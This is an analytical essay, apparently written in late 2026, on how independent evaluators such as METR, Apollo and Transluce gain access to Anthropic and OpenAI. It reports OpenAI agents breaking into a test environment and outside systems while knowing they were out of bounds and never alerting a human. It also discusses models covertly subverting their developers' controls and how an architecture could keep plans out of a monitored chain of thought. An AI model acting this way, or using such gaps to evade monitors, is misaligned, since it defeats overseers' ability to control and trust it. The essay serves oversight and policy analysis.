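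Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, criticized the investigation even though Redwood's chief scientist had taken part in it. He said it had covered a small part of the events, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

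Senator Josh Hawley cited the report when he opened an investigation in September and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). He asked about every incident in which OpenAI's agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, a scope well beyond what METR could examine. In response to questions from Hawley and another senator, OpenAI said it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

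Unlike METR, which investigated by invitation, state officials could legally demand evidence from OpenAI. Alabama had already subpoenaed the company by the time METR published (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Earlier in August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Other investigators may therefore still obtain evidence that METR never saw.

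METR's praise fairly describes how OpenAI treated the investigators once they arrived, but it is too generous about the investigation's scope. A developer following this precedent could choose the dates, exclude its own safeguards from review, and keep the right to redact anything non-public. In September, ten members of the House from both parties wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The same objection applies to an investigation whose limits the developer sets.

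### Hoping to be invited again

The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They added that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, but that they stood by their substantive claims.

There is a reasonable argument for this kind of caution. OpenAI had no legal duty to give METR access, and if openness made it look worse than its rivals, other developers would learn to refuse access. A slightly gentler report might therefore lead to several more investigations and leave the public knowing more overall.

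Even a small fear of not being invited back can have a large effect. Suppose METR thinks that restoring a redacted paragraph is worth 5 points and being invited to the next investigation is worth 100. If arguing over the paragraph lowers the chance of an invitation by more than five percentage points, METR does better by conceding. The same calculation applies to each further paragraph in dispute. Each concession looks minor, but together they could change the impression a report leaves.

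The footnote doesn't identify the decisions the investigators made differently. The findings don't read as if anyone had suppressed them. For example, the report states that no agent tried to alert a human and that agents often knew they were acting out of bounds. Readers have more reason to discount the tone and the praise for OpenAI, since the investigators vouched only for their claims about the seven questions. Even so, the limits on dates and topics probably kept more from the public than any softening of the language did.

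If a developer promised to invite investigators after any incident above a certain severity, on terms published before anyone knows the facts, the next invitation would depend less on how the last report turned out. Blumenthal wants to make independent audits mandatory, and used his letter to promote his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. A legal requirement would remove the fear that developers will stop inviting anyone. But if the developer could still choose its investigator, as it can choose its auditor under the Illinois law, METR would have to worry about losing the work to someone more accommodating.

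## Anthropic's employee-level access agreement with METR

An evaluator who already works inside a developer doesn't need a new invitation after each incident. On 12 September 2026, about two weeks after METR and Redwood published their report on the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators this kind of standing access. Anthropic and METR settled the terms a month later.

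### From the pledge to the agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wanted each company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether models behaved as intended during and after training. Without such evaluators, outsiders could not tell whether a company that promised to slow down was doing so. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei called the access "permanent" in a post on X quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026).

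Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He therefore said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, the company could not redact conclusions just because they were unfavourable. That left room for redactions on other grounds. OpenAI made a similar pledge a few days later.

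Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered less in private talks than in their pledges. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

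Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic made the strict demands mainly of new firms. In that case METR, which had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, may never have faced them, and it would be wrong to say that Anthropic conceded to METR in those three days.

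On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The two sides must have settled most of the terms before METR made the proposal, so METR probably meant it as a standard for the whole industry.

### What METR got

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, Reuters reported.

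METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

In return, the six have signed binding agreements and work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. In METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the strictest level of secrecy is "internally siloed", which presumably covers this team.

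METR didn't immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the announcement. Most of what outsiders know about the terms therefore comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic is also developing three tiers of access for evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
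| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is still working out a partnership that covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Reuters didn't report which tier Faculty will join. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

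### How the terms served both sides

The table compares what each side is known to have wanted with what METR and Anthropic agreed. The developers' positions come from talks that Anthropic and OpenAI held with several evaluators, so Anthropic may not have raised all of them with METR.

| Issue | Developers' position and interest | Evaluators' position and interest | Agreed with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
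| Publication | Editorial control, to prevent leaks | Control of their findings, so that readers believe them | No veto, but redactions in listed categories |
| Disputed redactions | Consent before anyone publishes confidential material | Openness about what is missing | METR can object publicly without revealing the content |
| Work for rivals | Minders, or a bar on working inside two developers at once, to stop secrets moving | Freedom to study the whole industry | A team separated from METR's other staff |
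| Depth | Employee-like access, minus the most valuable secrets | Broad access, to see what the developer sees | Employee-level access with three exclusions |

For publication, Anthropic accepted a list of confidential categories in its agreement with METR. A veto would protect a company from both leaks and criticism, whereas such a list protects it only from leaks. A developer that says it fears leaks but refuses a list is therefore probably worried about criticism too.

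Separation gives Anthropic much of the protection that a bar on serving rivals would, and it restricts METR less, because METR can still send other people to OpenAI or Google. It also keeps Anthropic's secrets away from METR staff who advise regulators. According to METR, a small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, and that office can evaluate Anthropic's models. The drawback is that METR can't combine what its own people know. Until 29 October, two weeks after the announcement, another METR team was studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and it could not use anything the six had seen.

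In the earlier worked example, employee-level access with listed redactions and no bar was worth 35 points to the developer, 5 fewer than no deal, so the developer would have refused. Separation makes such a package more attractive. Amodei's pledge also made failing to reach a deal worse for Anthropic, since he would have had to explain why the evaluators he had promised never arrived. By pledging publicly before the terms were settled, he gave evaluators bargaining power without their having to concede anything for it.

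METR also had the advantage of what ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* calls its "monopoly on trust". Few other organisations could have made Anthropic's promise look credible so quickly. SecureBio was in a weaker position and got weaker terms, although it had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report.

Reuters' account of the agreement omits some of what evaluators had asked for, including METR's request for private interviews. Anthropic's staff are allowed to talk freely to METR, but an employee who doubts a safety decision might not speak up with a manager in the room. Reuters also mentions no deadline for publication. Without one, an argument over one paragraph could delay a warning until the model it concerns is already in use. A simple remedy would be to let METR publish everything else on a fixed date and mark the disputed paragraph as withheld.

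The agreement also lacks protection from retaliation. Anthropic could comply with every term on publication and still end the arrangement after a harsh report. Requiring several months' notice before ending it, and giving METR the right to publish a final assessment, would make the threat of termination less effective.

### When the architecture is the risk

According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds model architecture details because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Such details can help evaluators assess risk. METR relied on them in its joint report of May 2026 to judge whether monitoring models' written reasoning could work.

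A model that passes each piece of text through 100 layers once can carry out about 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something down and continue from there. If its developer redesigned it to pass its internal results back through the same layers 50 times, it could carry out about 5,000 steps before writing anything. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought might miss an entire plan. A rival would want to know about such a design, and an evaluator who didn't know about it could wrongly conclude that the monitoring was adequate.

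Accounts differ on whether METR can see details of model architecture. Reuters lists architecture as off limits. An earlier Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic can redact "certain model architecture details", as does UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The difference matters because METR can still use these details to reach its conclusions if they are only redacted from what it publishes.

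Clubic's account suggests a mixture of the two. Anthropic normally withholds the architecture, but says it generally tries to share it when the stakes justify it and after internal approval. The redaction rule would then cover whatever METR had been shown.

This compromise is reasonable, but Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough, and METR may not know there is anything to ask about. Anthropic could reduce the problem by answering a fixed set of questions about every new model, such as whether it can pass information from one step to the next other than through written text. A rival would learn far less from a yes or no than from a diagram. The answers would be attestations, but METR's team works alongside Anthropic's researchers and might notice if one were false.

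For questions that need more detail, one or two members of the team could study the architecture if they promised not to work with another developer for, say, a year. This would restrict only the people who had seen what Anthropic most wants to protect, and METR's other staff could still work with other developers. If Anthropic still refused access, METR would need the right to report the refusal. Its right to dispute redactions may not cover this, because redactions apply to information METR has already seen.

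### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Faculty, and experts told Reuters that an evaluator's independence is in doubt when the developer selects it. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic shouldn't be the only one deciding what its reports disclose, and for the same reason it probably shouldn't be the only one choosing its evaluators.

According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to have the expertise to see how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Their access must extend to training and safeguards, and they must be free to publish.

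METR meets the financial requirement fairly well. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, alleges that METR has indirect ties to Anthropic through one of METR's donors. Even if that is right, such a donor has less influence over METR than a client would.

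Accenture is Anthropic's supplier and business partner. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying it $1 billion over five years, but the article is a polemic against Anthropic, so the figure needs confirmation. If correct, it comes to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could fairly say it doesn't depend on Anthropic. But Faculty, Accenture's subsidiary, is much smaller, and its managers would notice the loss of such a contract. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. To meet Anthropic's own standard, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating the company and doing other business with it.

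SecureBio's position raises a different objection, because SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says that requiring approval for new evaluators helps build a working relationship while they learn how its models operate. It also has good reason to be careful with a report on biological weapons, since parts of it could help an attacker. But a redaction category for hazardous biological details would address that danger without giving Anthropic control over the rest of the text. The chance of promotion to a higher tier also gives SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic during its trial.

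Governments could assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose them. Guests on ChinaTalk discussed jury duty for AI researchers. Choosing evaluators by lot would make it hard for a developer to favour lenient ones, though there may be few qualified people without ties to any developer.

### Six people and no legal powers

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also thinks the number of people should grow as the models become more capable.

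Whether six people are enough depends on the task. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 27.5 person-weeks. Six people working full time could do that much work in under five weeks, so the team can investigate several large questions a year.

The team can't read everything. Suppose it checks a random 5% of Anthropic's internal incident reports. If a problem shows up in 20 reports, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it shows up in only one, the chance is 5%. A small team can therefore find patterns, provided it chooses the sample itself, but will miss most isolated events. Krell is right that if the team reports no problems, readers shouldn't take that as proof that nothing happened.

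Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work inside it to spot dangerous decisions early. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. Krell pointed out that big banks have teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the more serious criticism that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose heavy penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model, and Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR can, however, publish what it finds, which American bank examiners generally can't. Because METR has to rely on publication instead of penalties, every redaction weakens the arrangement more than it would weaken a regulator.

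John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, was more positive. He told the same magazine that voluntary access of this kind is rare, and that a model going rogue is a business risk to its developer. A developer may therefore want evaluators for its own protection. That motive is weakest, and a penalty would matter most, when the evaluators recommend something expensive, such as delaying a release.

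Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators. This was one of five principles for AI legislation that he published on 30 November, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The government could also block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. Hot Air, a conservative blog, objects that people close to Anthropic would police its competitors. Letting the government appoint the evaluators would answer much of that objection and make the comparison with banks more accurate. Until Congress acts, Anthropic could include the terms in its SB 53 safety framework, which would make them enforceable in California, at least until Anthropic changed them.

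### What METR has published so far

By late November, METR's publication list included nothing from the embedded team. METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came from separate work. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the November project began well before the embedded evaluators arrived.

The November project also had different terms, which let Anthropic redact non-public information in general, according to Infobae. Restrictions on the embedded team cover only the listed categories, so the heavy redactions in November don't show that the October agreement has failed.

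Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which probably contains no customer data or legal advice and only partly concerns architecture. If those three categories are the only ones on the list, the embedded team could publish most of a similar analysis. But CNA's story gives them only as examples, and Anthropic also regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. If the list also covers anything that might help a rival go faster, the embedded team could lose as much of its evidence as its colleagues did. Anthropic could publish the full list of categories without revealing the secrets they protect.

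## OpenAI's access pledge and its November 2026 agreements

In September 2026, after Anthropic announced its plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made much the same promise as Amodei, pledging that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four evaluators. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI and its critics now disagree about what the company must still do to fulfill the pledge.

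### The pledge and the White House Accord

Altman pledged "employee-like access" in a post on X. The phrase describes how much an evaluator should see, but not which questions the evaluator should answer. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, took the post as a commitment to continued access, according to thezvi.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for the company on 29 September. According to the text that thezvi reproduces, each company should have an outside auditor or evaluator carry out "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board should receive the evaluator's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord does not specify what access the evaluator should get, so a company could probably comply by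 giving one evaluator a few weeks of limited access.

An evaluator probably couldn't enforce either the pledge or the accord in court. The accord has more political weight because OpenAI made it alongside its competitors and in front of the president. If Altman drops his pledge, he mainly risks criticism from people who remember it, but the pledge is more demanding. An evaluator negotiating with OpenAI would do best to cite the pledge when arguing about depth of access, and the accord when insisting that a board committee read the findings.

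ITPro reported that OpenAI presented the November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi pointed out, though he thought the claim about the accord was plausible. The November projects concentrate on whether models behave as their developers intend. The accord also covers controls on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI would need other assessments for those controls.

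### Four agreements on different terms

OpenAI and Apollo Research had both published their opening positions by the end of September. OpenAI listed four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before the findings were published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A week later, Apollo called for "employee-equivalent access" in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

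Under the four agreements, each evaluator studies a different question using different material. Two of the agreements involve reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.

| Evaluator | Question | What OpenAI agreed to open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, flagged behaviour |
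| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its own tests missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, documents supporting OpenAI's safety arguments |
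| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. OpenAI defined METR's first assessment by a training run rather than a number of weeks. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

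Goodfire's project is the least like an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks the project looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The project may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public learns little from such work about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

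Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI approves each member of the team after security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest checks. Transluce can request more access during the work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

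Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests caught deception reliably in its public models but missed it in an internal one, Transluce could publish only the first result, which could mislead readers unless it found a way to warn them that the restriction had affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. That satisfies the accord's requirement for a report to the board, but thezvi notes that OpenAI had such a committee at the time of the Hugging Face incident, and that the committee either wasn't told what it needed to know or failed to act.

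The publication terms are still better than those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also made their own terms and the outputs of unreleased models confidential. As recently as August 2026, METR and Redwood Research had tested OpenAI's monitoring under terms that did not let them disclose redactions independently, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

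### What Apollo may see, ask and publish

Apollo got its own questions into the agreement. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, it listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
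2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have never attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The agreement covers all four claims. Apollo will publish one report on the first and another on the other three, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The word "simply" leaves some room for argument when a finding is both unfavorable and confidential. For example, Apollo might find that a training method taught models to deceive, and OpenAI might sincerely consider that method a trade secret. Apollo could then offer to report, without describing the method,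 that training had created an incentive to deceive.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the permitted grounds as "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These grounds matter more than the limits on redaction, because Apollo can tell readers that a paragraph has been redacted but may not know that a withheld document exists.

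Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's equipment and can discuss confidential subjects only with employees OpenAI has approved. If another OpenAI employee contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI told NPR, which produced the story, that assessors can ask to talk to people it hasn't yet approved. Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

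Apollo can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, it used attestations to fill gaps in its evidence. Apollo also needs them to publish information it has already learned but can't establish independently.

OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule. An engineer in casual conversation may be wrong or have incomplete information, and a published remark from inside the company would look like an admission. The process also helps Apollo by catching such errors before they reach its report.

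### When OpenAI declines to attest

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks while staff used a new model internally. This bears on Apollo's third claim, because a model could have attempted subversion during those weeks without anyone noticing. Apollo then asks OpenAI to attest that the system was off.

If OpenAI attests to a fact, Apollo can publish it, subject to any redactions. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for other evidence, such as monitoring logs with two weeks missing, and publish what the logs show without an attestation. But the logs may be outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI would decide whether to widen that scope.

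Without the logs, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. It presumably can't describe the engineer's statement in detail, since that would amount to publishing it. Readers would learn that Apollo couldn't confirm the third claim, but perhaps not that the problem was two missing weeks of monitoring.

They also wouldn't know why OpenAI had declined. The engineer might have been mistaken, or the statement might have been true and embarrassing. Suppose Apollo initially puts the chance that the engineer is right at 70%, and that OpenAI never attests to anything false but declines to confirm 40% of true statements. After a refusal, that chance falls to (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1), or about 48%, so Apollo still couldn't tell whether the engineer was right.

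If OpenAI declined to confirm only 10% of true statements, the same refusal would cut the probability to about 19%. So a developer that readily confirms awkward facts gets more benefit of the doubt when it declines. This gives OpenAI a reason to attest freely, provided Apollo publishes how often it asked and how often OpenAI declined.

A better rule would make OpenAI choose between three answers: the engineer's statement is wrong, the company can't establish whether it is right, or the company won't say. If OpenAI said the statement was wrong, that would itself be an attestation, and the company would be taking a serious risk if it lied. If OpenAI wouldn't say, Apollo could do as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends and draw an unfavourable conclusion unless the company had a good reason. None of this would require OpenAI to reveal a trade secret.

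### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics say the agreements give evaluators less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell outsiders what they are missing. The projects are also short and narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

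thezvi makes what is probably the most important criticism, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators in his September essay. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, is a good example of a question that an evaluator with an employee's access could investigate and that these four agreements don't cover.

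Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator. This objection is less persuasive, because the evaluators are answering different questions and don't all need the same records. But separate deals do make it harder for the evaluators to jointly insist on the same minimum terms.

OpenAI says the access is deep, and Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors would use some of the most sensitive tools and models its own researchers have. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI set out protocols for matters such as resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and giving the company time to respond before publication. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". The planned second projects with Transluce and METR support that expectation.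 Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but thought the projects were a reasonable first step.

The lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse OpenAI as much as the company implies. Altman supplied his own standard by comparing evaluators with employees, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. The comparison is vague because few employees can see everything, and someone in sales sees very different material from someone who trains models. METR suggested a better version in October, quoted by Mother Jones, asking for access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An OpenAI researcher studying deception would presumably have access to Slack and be able to ask a colleague a question without prior approval.

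OpenAI could also argue that "employee-like" access was never meant to match an employee's access exactly. Anthropic's agreement with METR has exclusions too. But that agreement gives broad access and excludes a few kinds of information, while OpenAI's agreements define a narrow task and provide the material for it. An evaluator can notice something unexpected much more easily under Anthropic's approach.

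OpenAI's announcement offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That is a fair description of the agreements, but it promises much less than Altman did, so the critics are right that the November terms don't fulfil the pledge. Whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge depends on what follows the pilots. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by giving a date for employee-like access and naming the exceptions it wants.

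### "One part of one model's training"

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks continued.

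According to Chen, the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, along with its transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Infobae reported that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. The two accounts may describe the same access. Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope, so they may disagree about whether more access will follow.

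The November announcement supports Apollo on one point. OpenAI promised first-stage access to selected public and unreleased "models", in the plural, and to relevant training data and test results. Choosing a single run would make the plural meaningless, and a reader of the announcement would have expected more. OpenAI can reply that "selected" and "relevant" leave the choice to the company.

The purpose of the assessment favours Apollo more strongly. One training run can provide evidence about whether that run encouraged subversion, but it can't show what models did afterwards in internal use. Even if Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions out of a million and found no attempts at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or about 300 attempts in total. To support a claim that models never attempted subversion, Apollo would also need to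 know how well OpenAI's monitors covered the other sessions.

Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had announced in November. Its researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo did something similar when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

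Apollo's right to discuss its conditions and limitations in public gave it some leverage here. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called this right "meta-transparency" and described it as essential to the pilot. OpenAI has reason to care about public complaints from Apollo because, as Faisal notes, it has resisted government-led oversight by arguing that the industry can invite outside experts instead. A public dispute with one of those experts weakens that argument. But it may also make OpenAI's managers more cautious about what they show Apollo next, so Apollo can't complain in public often.

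The two sides could have avoided much of this by attaching a schedule to the agreement. For each of the four claims, it would have listed the models, records and staff that Apollo needed, and the date by which OpenAI would provide them. OpenAI could still have excluded some items for security reasons, but Apollo would have known before starting which claims it could not assess.

### What employees may tell an auditor

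In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical point of contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Some OpenAI staff took the dismissals as a sign that talking to auditors could be risky for them.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by thezvi. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said their misconduct went beyond that and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

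The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders don't know exactly what information the researchers shared, whether the rules clearly prohibited it, or what else OpenAI says they did. A company might keep such details private for good legal reasons or to hide a weak case. thezvi reports that most outside commentators believe the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, but that record can't establish what happened in October.

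In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three urged the company to honour its September commitment to embed outside auditors. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. OpenAI thus endorsed the commitment again in October, so Altman's post is harder to dismiss as a slip. After the November announcement, Korbak called the post an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's promise.

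The dismissals affect how much an auditor can learn, whatever the reason for them. Auditors get more from documents when they know which ones to request, and employees often tell them. An auditor with formal permission to speak to an engineer may still learn nothing if the engineer is afraid to answer.

A rule about conversations can keep as much information from an auditor as a refusal to hand over files. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five employees know about a problem that isn't in any document, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. The auditor then has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If a duty to involve the company, or the memory of three dismissed colleagues, reduces each employee's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to 23%.

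A developer still needs some rules, because otherwise an employee could pass on customer data or an unrelated trade secret and say it was for an audit. Anthropic restricts the subjects employees can discuss, whereas OpenAI approves the people who can speak. OpenAI's approach makes leaks easier to control, but it also means the company can tell who is likely to have spoken.

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Clear rules would help even if they were strict, because an employee who can't tell what is allowed will usually stay silent. METR's October proposal for private staff interviews would go further. The state laws in California and Illinois protect some reports to the attorney general, but making such a report is a drastic step. Employees also need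 protection for more ordinary conversations, such as telling an auditor which log to read.

OpenAI and its evaluators could write that protection into their agreements. OpenAI would promise not to discipline an employee for answering an auditor's question in good faith, unless the subject was on a short list of exclusions. The evaluator would keep the information confidential, so an honest mistake about what was excluded would do little damage. OpenAI would also have to let employees approach the evaluator without telling a manager first. Its agreement with Apollo currently prevents this for employees who aren't on the approved list.

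## Two older inspection disputes: chemical plants and Chinese audit papers

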